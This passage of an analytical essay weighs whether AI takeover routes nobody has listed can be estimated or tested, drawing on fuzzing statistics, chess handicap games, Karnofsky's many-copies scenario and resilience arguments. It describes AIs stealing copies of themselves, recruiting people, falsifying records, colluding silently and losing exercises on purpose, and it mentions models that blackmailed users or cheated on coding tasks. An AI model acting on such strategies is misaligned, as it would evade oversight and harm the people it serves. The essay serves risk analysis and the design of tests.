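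Software security researcher Marcel Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, which means testing a program with many random inputs. He treated each input as an animal caught by a biologist and each distinct program behavior as a species. If a million inputs produce 50 behaviors that each occurred once, the chance that the next input produces a new behavior is about 1 in 20,000. An input that triggers an undiscovered flaw should also make the program do something new, so the chance that the next input reveals such a flaw is at most about 1 in 20,000. Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

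The calculation assumes that the next observation comes from the same process as the earlier ones, with the same probabilities. An attacker who searches deliberately violates this assumption. For example, Mythos Preview found an old flaw in FFmpeg by reading the code. Millions of random files had failed to expose the flaw, so the chance that one more would do so was presumably tiny. Böhme and his colleagues showed that the usual estimate is much too low even for fuzzing programs that learn by saving the inputs that did something new and building on them.

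Defenders' responses also change how intruders break in. In the invented record of 100 break-ins, the 4% estimate applies to intruders who could still use deceptive messages and stolen passwords. If the defenders blocked every method on the list, every later break-in would use a new method, whatever the estimate had been. The record couldn't show how many later break-ins to expect, because intruders might give up or might be very good at finding new methods.

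The estimate also depends on how people sort the observations. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, each a different flaw. If each flaw is its own kind, the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 100%. If investigators sorted the flaws into broad types and only one type appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 1 in 90.

The method gives no answer for an event that has never happened, because there are no observations to divide by. Statisticians can still set an upper limit on the event's probability. If it has not happened in a number of independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below three divided by that number. For example, 300 releases of AI models without a takeover would suggest a chance of less than 1% per release. This assumes that the releases were equally dangerous. Past releases are good evidence about releasing more models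 like them, but the argument about takeover is mostly about models more capable than any so far.

### The chance that a rebuttal is wrong

Even a good argument that a route would fail might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this does to very small risk estimates. If an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall chance is:

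P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part covers the cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers those where it is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

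Assuming an error rate of only one in a thousand is generous. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were examined as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Experts can also leave out something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but they left out of their model a reaction involving lithium-7 that produced most of the energy.

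The same formula applies to a rebuttal of a takeover route. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies that a route has only a 0.1% chance of working. Someone who had previously put it at 10% thinks the argument is good but has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the person would go back to 10%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

The route is now about a ninth as likely to work as the person had thought before, but still about eleven times as likely as the rebuttal implies. If skeptics did the same for five independent routes that each started at 10%, the total risk would fall from 41.0% to 5.3%, whereas taking all five rebuttals at face value would put it at 0.5%. If all five rebuttals relied on the same doubtful assumption, so that they were either all sound or all flawed, the total would be 4.5%.

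The possibility of error is a good reason not to treat a refuted route as impossible, but rebuttals are still useful. Error matters most for extremely low estimates. Ord and colleagues point out that it makes little difference to moderate estimates and lowers extremely high ones. For example, someone whose argument implies a 99% chance of takeover, who thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise say 10%, should say about 81%.

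### Checking an argument with another one

A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can greatly reduce the chance of error. Ord and colleagues use the example of the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. Physicists argued that any such black hole would decay almost at once. They added that one that didn't decay would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, in which case any danger would already be evident from natural black holes made by cosmic rays. Finally, they calculated that if both arguments failed, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

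A skeptic can make a stronger case against a takeover route by rebutting it in several independent ways. If two rebuttals of one route each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. titotal's objections to nanobots are partly independent, because the difficulty of building with diamond and the slow pace of experiments are separate problems. But if several rebuttals assume that an AI will be about as capable as the best human scientists, they would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

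Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong, either. An earlier accelerator in New York had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion.

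Some safety claims are more precise than any argument could justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even if the physics is very good, the chance that it contains a mistake must be far larger than that.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

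The formula can also be applied to the claim that a list of routes is complete. Suppose that after all the rebuttals, the listed routes have a total chance of 5%. An analyst then has to estimate how likely it is that the list is missing something important, and how likely an unlisted route would be to work if so:

| Chance that an unlisted route would work, if the list is incomplete | Total risk if there is a 20% chance that the list is incomplete | Total risk if there is a 50% chance |
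|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 28.8% |

The table treats listed and unlisted routes as independent, so the totals would be lower if they had a shared prerequisite.

Neither input comes from data. The fault tree experiments suggest that an analyst's first guess for the missing part will be too low, and the doctors' answers suggest that a few vivid examples could make the guess too high. Ord and colleagues thought the chance of disaster when the argument fails was the hardest part of their formula to estimate. They expected few people to dispute that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the collider. For takeover, the choice between 1% and 50% depends mainly on how good the AI would be at finding a route that everyone else had missed.

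## Does the record of computer security carry over to a whole society?

People who expect an AI takeover often reason from computer security to society. Skilled, well-paid defenders of software keep missing vulnerabilities that attackers later find. A society is far more complicated than any program, and nobody has checked it the way programmers check code. These people conclude that an opponent more capable than any human hacker should be able to find a way to take over that nobody has listed.

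The security record supports the claim that the defenders will be surprised, since experts overlooked a flaw in OpenBSD for 27 years. But most of the surprises were new flaws of familiar kinds, and the victims usually lost data, money or time. The further conclusion that the defenders will lose everything depends on society resembling software in several specific ways.

### How a society differs from a program

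An attacker can often get a copy of a program and practice on it in private. When Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD for flaws, the runs that found nothing didn't alert anyone. But there is only one society to attack, and people may notice a failed attempt. Suppose each new idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. An attacker who can test a thousand ideas in private has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 1% for an attacker who can try only ten before the defenders respond.

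Attackers can practice unnoticed in some parts of society. A chatbot that talks to millions of people could learn which approaches persuade them without anyone realizing it was experimenting, and a fraudster can test a bank's checks with small payments. The difference from computer security therefore matters less for persuasion and fraud than for weapons or open force.

Software attacks also spread quickly because every copy of a program has the same flaw. No two hospitals or armies work the same way, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next. Physical projects are slower, and they leave evidence such as deliveries and electricity bills. Society would become more like software if most organizations came to rely on the same few AI models, because one way of corrupting a model could then work in every organization that uses it.

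Breaking into a system is also different from controlling a country. An intruder in a power company's network might be able to cut off the electricity, but that wouldn't make anyone obey the intruder. A program follows its instructions no matter who wrote them, while people can refuse an order, ask for confirmation or change the rules. When Germany forged British banknotes during the Second World War, for example, the Bank of England stopped issuing notes above £5.

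Some differences favor the attackers. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines, but nobody can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice that way. Societies also developed their defenses against human opponents, who need sleep and fear prison. Police and courts may be much less effective against an opponent that can copy itself.

Finally, an attacker can't learn everything by thinking. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that a chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. In the real world, people often have to act on limited information, and greater intelligence helps only up to a point. Even a perfect physicist could not forecast the weather on a particular day next year without impossibly precise measurements.

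### The chess analogy

Chess ratings put numbers on the proponents' analogy, in which a beginner is sure to lose to Magnus Carlsen. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100. Carlsen's was 2853, so the formula gives titotal about one chance in 24,000. Against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549, he had about one in 1.3 million.

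titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent." But the rating formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. Humanity would start with far more resources than a newly built AI, so titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at its strongest setting on the chess site Lichess.

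With an extra queen, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, he started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful because it sits in a corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

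titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. He added that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one that did not.

Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that the other player will answer perfectly, so it doesn't set the kinds of traps that would catch an amateur. Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since made versions specially for games in which it starts with missing pieces. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that one of them beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 14 to 2. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match against strong players who had plenty of time to think and could win prize money:

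| The person's advantage | Players | Program | The person's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | titotal, rated about 1100 | Stockfish | Lost 1 of 10 |
| Two bishops | titotal | Stockfish | Won 2, lost 2 |
| Rook | titotal | Stockfish | About 50 games before his first win |
| Knight | titotal | Stockfish | Lost every game |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, slow games | Leela | Won 5, drew 8, lost 18 |
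| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, fast games | Leela | Won 9, drew 11, lost 39 |
| Knight | Nakamura, fast games | Leela | Lost 14–2 |

Leela's developers estimate that in fast games a person with an extra queen needs to be close to International Master strength to break even. titotal would presumably lose almost every game, so his main result depended on playing a program that wasn't designed for the task. As recently as 2020, according to a headline in the *'AI chess' directory*, Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. People who judge from one generation of programs can therefore badly underestimate how large an advantage they need.

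But his broader conclusion still holds. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes the same point with a more extreme handicap, noting that even a poor player can beat a program that has only its king and pawns. The disagreement is therefore about how large humanity's advantage is, and evidence from chess can't settle that. Leela's developers can estimate the break-even point for each missing piece because their programs have played over a million such games, but nobody has any record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI.

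The handicap games suggest that an advantage is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody won without playing at least 97% accurately by Lichess's measure, even with an extra rook. Humanity's resources would likewise be worth much less if governments didn't know how to use them against an AI.

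More time also helped the weaker side. Leela's developers estimate that players with an extra rook did about 600 rating points better against it in slow games than in fast ones. An AI in the real world wouldn't have to wait its turn, so rules that make it wait, such as requiring human approval before it moves money or starts machinery, could help people a great deal.

titotal acknowledges that real conflicts allow secrecy, betrayal and new technology, all of which favor the more intelligent side. Against this, he imagines humanity discovering a rogue AI early, when it would still depend on people for electricity, and remarks that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm." One reader replied that "a malevolent AGI isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position." This seems right if the AI can choose when to act. It could still make a mistake,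 or be in a hurry because a rival might act first.

### Winning by numbers

An AI's disadvantage in resources might not last. Holden Karnofsky argues in the blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the fact that training an AI system takes much more computing power than running it. Suppose that around 2036 a company builds a system that can do anything a person can do remotely on a computer. Using published estimates of the computing power needed for training and running, he calculates that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the computing power that trained the system. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.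 The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that these systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. If people realized this early, they could shut down the data centers, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit people to rent property and servers, falsify a company's records so that they appear to be working on its business, or make a deal with a government. Once the AIs had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

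This plan works only if there are enough AIs, they can cooperate, and they could control enough property, so a skeptic has to dispute at least one of these. Rebutting the nanotechnology route would not affect this plan, which doesn't require a brilliant discovery. The plan doesn't depend on the record of computer security either, because the defenders could know about every step and still lose.

The number of copies depends heavily on the cost of running each one. The newer Astra model's attack on Zero Energy cost about $11.20 an hour. At that price, one copy running around the clock would cost about $98,000 a year, which is not much for more than four times a full-time employee's hours. But 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. Prices could fall a long way by 2036, so this doesn't refute Karnofsky. But it suggests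 there may be far fewer of the first human-level systems than he calculated, which would give people more time to respond.

The assumption that AIs would cooperate is also a strong one. Karnofsky says that even if rival companies and governments had their own AIs, this would not help if all the AIs wanted something different from what people want and were willing to work together. That is true, but every system would have to turn against its users or at least stay silent about the ones that did. If a few reported the plan, people could act while the AIs still depended on human-run data centers. Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily than models from different companies, so humanity would be safer with several independent suppliers than with one.

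### Capability and power

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can avoid giving AI that much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its environment). People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors mainly because they have better tools, not better brains.

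By this account, the same AI model could be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A model that can plan a military campaign has far more power if it commands drones than if it can only answer questions. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," Narayanan said in a podcast interview that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. He added that power also depends on the environment where people deploy the system, which is "something that we control."

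Chess ratings alone can't predict the outcome of a takeover attempt because they measure capability in a game whose rules give both players the same power. People may be unable to make an AI less intelligent, but they can decide how much power it has, such as whether it controls a factory.

Whether they control the environment is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the most consequential fields, lagging decades behind what it can technically do, because organizations and regulators take time to adapt. That would limit the power people hand over to AI, but not the power an AI takes, for example by breaking into a bank. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They are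 writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of an AI acting for itself.

Competition could also weaken people's control over AI. A company might give its AI more authority than it would like because its rivals had already done so, which could lead to the gradual handover that Sotala describes.

### Recovering from surprises

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more hopeful lesson from the record of computer security. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, including worms that spread by themselves and caused billions of dollars in damage. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't respond by restricting computers.

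Attackers and defenders have both had free access for years to tools that find flaws faster than any person. Defenders could use them more effectively because they had fuller access to their own systems. So the internet kept working even though attackers kept surprising the defenders.

The two researchers want governments to invest in resilience, their term for this capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies need help finding their own security flaws. For engineered diseases, the researchers recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They prefer building resilience to relying on restrictions on powerful AI models, which they think would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Resilience also gives some protection against routes to takeover that no one has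 listed. For example, a hospital that can operate without its computers is better protected whatever disables them.

In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up humanity's preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track." That is hard to reconcile with his and Kapoor's own view that the US government has done little to improve resilience and is poor at the coordination this requires.

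Karnofsky also thinks civilization is fairly robust, since it survived two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse. But he thinks those wars are a poor guide to an opponent with human abilities, greater numbers and more resources. In every past recovery, people were still in charge afterward and could rebuild. Software companies can learn from a break-in because they are still in business afterward. A successful takeover would, by definition, remove that opportunity, so past recoveries are reassuring only about attacks that fall short of a takeover.

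Resilience could still make a takeover harder by making it safer to shut down infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between surviving an AI's attack and surviving the damage people do when they restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain the AI. The paper suggests national plans like those for supplying food and water after a disaster. A government that could feed people for a month without the internet would be more willing to shut down data centers, and harder for an AI to blackmail with threats of disruption.

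### Would a misaligned AI succeed?

Yudkowsky and Soares think such precautions would be useless against a superintelligence. They compare humanity's position to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military." Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), treats this as an open question, even if the AI's goals do conflict with ours.

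In the book's main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it in secret, gains access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees each step as a chance to stop Sable. Better security could prevent the theft, and cheaper AI models could monitor Sable's messages and memory for signs of a plot. He also finds it implausible that people would blame human hackers for Sable's attacks and never suspect an AI, since they would already know that AIs could do such things.

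These objections are strongest against Sable, and they apply to other routes only if they also need stolen copies, secret messages or access to a laboratory. Many probably would need at least one of these.

Kraus's doubts about experiments apply more widely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to rely on simulations, get the most out of existing data, design its technology with large safety margins and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research enormously, but he doubts that inventing self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people.

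Kraus also points out that billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents might oppose any single system that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough, as long as most of the agents wouldn't join a conspiracy. Neither side has evidence about AI systems that capable.

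### How capable would the AI have to be?

How well the comparison with computer security holds depends partly on how capable the AI is:

| What happens in computer security | AI about as capable as skilled people | AI far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders overlook routes | Likely to happen in society too, mostly through new versions of familiar attacks | Likely, with a greater chance of something completely new |
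| Attackers practice in private | Possible for hacking, fraud and persuasion | Possible for more routes, if the AI can predict people and physical processes from existing data |
| One flaw works everywhere at once | Only where organizations share software or AI models | The same, though the AI might find more weaknesses that people share |
| Defenders recover and learn | Likely, unless AIs are very numerous or already control essential systems | Uncertain, because it might not act until recovery was impossible |

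The security record is good evidence that an AI as capable as skilled people would find some way into computers that its defenders had overlooked, but weak evidence that this would be enough for a takeover. Human spies and criminals have been finding such openings for decades without taking over a country. To take over, an AI with similar abilities would need something they lacked, such as Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies or authority that people had already given it.

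Human attackers' failure to take over a society is much weaker evidence that an AI far more capable than people would fail. They may have failed because they couldn't plan well enough, or because a society is hard to control however well someone plans. An AI could overcome only the first obstacle by being more intelligent. The security record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it includes no attacker much more capable than the defenders in every respect.

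The answer also depends on how society changes before such an AI exists. If software comes to run more factories, banks and armies, an AI could do more by breaking into software alone. But if organizations keep people who can run these by hand, the AI would also have to defeat or recruit those people.

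## Can a claim about unnamed routes be tested?

Suppose a skeptic shows that an AI could not take over with nanobots, then that it could not do so with a pathogen, and each time a proponent answers that the AI would find another way. If the proponent would give that answer to any rebuttal, however good, their confidence can't come from the scenarios. The skeptic can fairly ask where it does come from and what would reduce it. A proponent who can't answer has given no way to test the claim, much like a preacher who predicts the end of the world and explains away each year it doesn't happen.

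Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and say at the start of the essay that critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Most of the essay is about what AIs would want, not how they would win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AIs alien motives that nobody intended. Barnett and his co-founders reply that such a theory should predict something about the AIs people use today, and that nobody can test it if it covers only future superintelligences. They compare suspecting friendly chatbots of having murderous goals to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. They argue that both suspicions fit everything anyone has observed, but neither is plausible without specific evidence.

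The essay is not entirely consistent about this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks as signs of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are distinctly human and so support the opposite theory. If observations can favor one theory over the other, both are at least partly testable. Barnett and colleagues have a better complaint, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to the evidence afterward instead of making predictions beforehand. The same complaint applies to unnamed routes, since it is very easy to say there is another route after one has been rebutted.

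Dubber and Lazar (2025) think a catastrophe is possible, but they make a related complaint in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that most accounts of losing control of AI show only that disaster is conceivable. These accounts don't explain how an AI would turn its goals into damage, so they give governments little guidance and a reason to wait for clearer signs. Dubber and Lazar describe their own route, in which a military loses control of an autonomous cyberweapon it built, and the weapon copies itself across the internet and attacks power, water and fuel supplies.

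Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such a weapon. They also identify its weakest point, deciding for itself what to do once inside a network, so other people can check their account. AISI has since found that models can complete long simulated attacks unaided, which makes that weak point less of an obstacle, although nobody was defending the networks. It is less clear whether a large model could run well across many unreliable machines, but Dubber and Lazar think a few years of engineering could solve that problem.

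Even a detailed account usually has a gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sets out several dangers step by step, notes that the harm from a cyberattack depends on its target. A full description of the break-in may therefore give little idea of how many people it would hurt.

### Why the opposite claim is no easier to test

One success could disprove the claim that no route to takeover works, but no number of failures could prove it. The same is true of RAND's hypothesis about extinction. A success would also prove the opposite claim, that some route works, which no number of failures could disprove.

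Computer security has the same asymmetry. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) points out that people can observe that a system is insecure, when someone breaks into it, but can never observe that it is secure. A prediction that something will happen also can't be refuted unless it has a deadline. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

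A prediction that AI will take over can be proved wrong only if it has a deadline, such as 2035. A deadline wouldn't make the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, testable now, because nobody can check it until someone builds a superintelligence.

In principle, the skeptic's claim that no route works is easier to test than the claim that some unnamed route does, because one successful takeover would refute it. But nobody could make use of that correction after a takeover, so neither side can settle the question by waiting for the outcome, and both have to argue from smaller events.

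Unfalsifiable warnings also make it hard to choose between precautions. Herley describes a ratchet, in which a new attack can always justify another safeguard but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. Someone who appealed only to unnamed routes could justify any restriction on AI in this way, but could not rank the restrictions. A claim that particular safeguards are sufficient is much easier to test. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face refuted any claim that OpenAI's precautions during its tests were sufficient.

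The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories improve when people look for counterexamples and revise the theories in response. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating security claims the same way. A skeptic could do this by replacing "AI could never take over" with a claim such as "this model, with this much access, could not gain control of this power grid from these defenders." If the model gained control even once, that would refute the claim and show the skeptic which part to change.

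### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky replies to the charge of unfalsifiability that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. This is true of some things. For example, nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. In the chess analogy, too, the result is easier to predict than the moves.

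But people have good grounds for predicting the endpoint in these cases. Physicists have measured the decay of huge numbers of atoms, and chess players have ratings based on thousands of games. There is no such record for AI takeovers. A theory that predicts an endpoint usually also predicts something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell other astronomers where to look for it next week, and a climate model that predicts temperatures in 2100 also predicts them in 2040.

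Barnett and his co-founders expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages. Their example of something in the middle is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. AIs at that stage could resist control only in some circumstances, so people could notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this misses the difficulty, because the methods that keep an AI safe must still work once it is strong enough to win, and a failure then would be final. They compare AIs to captive dragons, which would be just as dangerous when fully grown however fast they grew. Barnett and his co-founders answer that dragons don't exist, so the comparison is not evidence of anything.

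The intermediate stages are useful for testing claims about routes even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the final stage. If more capable AIs are better at finding routes that nobody has listed, they should first find unexpected ways to achieve smaller goals. Recent incidents fit that prediction, but they also fit the views of skeptics who expect AIs to become very capable and to misbehave in ways that people can fix.

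Proponents sometimes use the example of a dog in a burning house. If the fire spreads, that favors someone who predicted it would spread and kill the dog over someone who expected it to go out. But until the fire reaches the dog, the evidence doesn't favor that prediction over one that the fire would spread and the dog would survive. Similarly, AI getting better at hacking is evidence against the view that AI would never be good at it. It does much less to settle the argument between people who agree that AI will be very capable but disagree about whether it could win.

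### Why the details are missing

Michael Nielsen, a researcher who takes the danger seriously, thinks both sides face obstacles that have nothing to do with who is right. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes them as three "persuasion paradoxes":

- The most convincing argument would be a detailed route to extinction, but publishing one could help somebody follow it.
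- A sufficiently convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never come true.
- If people can describe a route in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence.

An AI investor complained to Nielsen that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was worth preserving.

Nielsen acknowledges that these obstacles would exist whether or not the danger was real. They are a good reason not to treat missing details as strong evidence against the risk, but they are not evidence for it.

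Someone who knows a route that is too dangerous to publish can still show it to a few trusted experts. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that when the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they gave him specific claims about which materials would work and why. A proponent with a detailed route could also publish a digital fingerprint of it, as Anthropic did with software flaws, and reveal the details later. Someone with only a strong feeling that a route exists couldn't do this, but outsiders can't tell the two apart if neither reveals anything to anyone.

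We shouldn't expect people to list everything a superintelligence might do, though they might be able to describe a plan that only a superintelligence could carry out. But it is reasonable to ask for a plan from someone who thinks AIs about as capable as people could take over, because those AIs would be using ideas that people could also have. Karnofsky supplies such a plan.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to how much evidence people want before they are convinced. Nielsen compares the debate to the early study of climate change. In the early 20th century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they used different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s.

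Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and that it may be harder than climate science because a superintelligence could make a decisive move that nobody can predict. But climate scientists came to agree because they built models that measurements could contradict. The comparison supports taking an early warning seriously, and also suggests that proponents should be trying to make forecasts that could turn out to be wrong.

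### What should change people's minds?

Proponents and skeptics can sometimes agree on what to look for. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One important question was whether AIs would be able to copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. The two groups did not converge in their views, but they did identify evidence that could change them.

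Some appeals to unnamed routes rest on measurements. Google's yearly counts of zero-days make it reasonable to expect attackers to use dozens of unlisted flaws next year. If the count fell to five without detection getting worse, that expectation would be wrong. AISI's tests on Zero Energy measured a capability and could have shown that the Astra models were no better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

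Other appeals to unnamed routes can't be tested, because no result would count against them. A proponent might say that a superintelligence would find a way to take over. If a model fails, the proponent says that it is not yet superintelligent. If it succeeds, the proponent takes that as evidence of the danger, and if it behaves well, as evidence that it is hiding something.

Anyone who would worry more about unnamed routes after an AI won an exercise against a network's defenders has to worry less after it lost, by the rules of probability, though not necessarily by as much. Suppose someone thinks a well-defended network is equally likely to have many routes open to an AI or only a few. The AI has a 50% chance of winning an exercise if there are many, and a 5% chance if there are few. A win should raise the probability of many open routes from 50% to 91%, and a loss should lower it to 34%.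 Five losses in a row should lower it to about 4%, if each exercise is a fresh attempt.

The AI might lose on purpose, which weakens this evidence but doesn't make it worthless. If there is a 20% chance that the AI would deliberately lose all five exercises, whether many routes are open or few, then five losses lower the probability that many routes are open from 50% to 22%, instead of to 4%. Someone certain that the AI would lose on purpose would stay at 50% and have no reason to run the exercises.

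Several kinds of result would be informative:

| What to observe | Suggests few open routes | Suggests many open routes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a network with an active security team, by any method the AI chooses | Capable models fail repeatedly | They win repeatedly, by methods the team had not listed |
| Results for newer models | They stop improving, even though the models get better at other tasks | They improve with each new model |
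| What happens after testers close the best route | The AI gets stuck | The AI soon finds another that works about as well |
| Attempts to recruit people for physical work | People refuse, or report the AI | People do the work without asking what it is for |
| AIs running outside their developers' control | They run out of money, or people quickly shut them down | They earn money, copy themselves and keep running |

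Unlike AISI's published tests, the attack exercises would need a security team that responds. The testers would also have to let the AI choose its methods, because an exercise that allows only three kinds of attack can't reveal a fourth, and a model's failure in it would be evidence only about those three. The defenders should write down the routes they expect before the exercise begins, so that nobody can claim afterward to have foreseen the one that worked.

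The network exercises wouldn't show whether an AI could get physical work done. Testing whether it could recruit people is harder, because a realistic test requires that they not know what is going on, so researchers might have to deceive them. Researchers could begin with harmless tasks, but whether people would deliver a mysterious package for a stranger may not show what they would do if the request seemed dangerous.

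A run of failures would also go out of date, so testers would have to repeat the exercises with each new model. If today's best models lost 30 exercises against good security teams, that would be substantial evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about one released a year later. If models became much more capable over several generations and still did no better against the same defenders, a proponent would need to explain keeping the same confidence in unnamed routes.

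## Is there an argument that covers every route at once?

A skeptic can try to rebut all the routes at once by looking for something they all need. If an AI could not get it, every route would fail, including the ones nobody has thought of. In the earlier example, all five routes needed recruits, so proof that the AI could not recruit anyone brought the total risk to zero.

The usual candidates for requirements shared by every route are a motive to take over, access to the people or machines that could do it, concealment, and the ability to keep operating without human help. These resemble RAND's four capabilities for causing human extinction, but a takeover can succeed with less than extinction requires.

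### Four things a takeover might need

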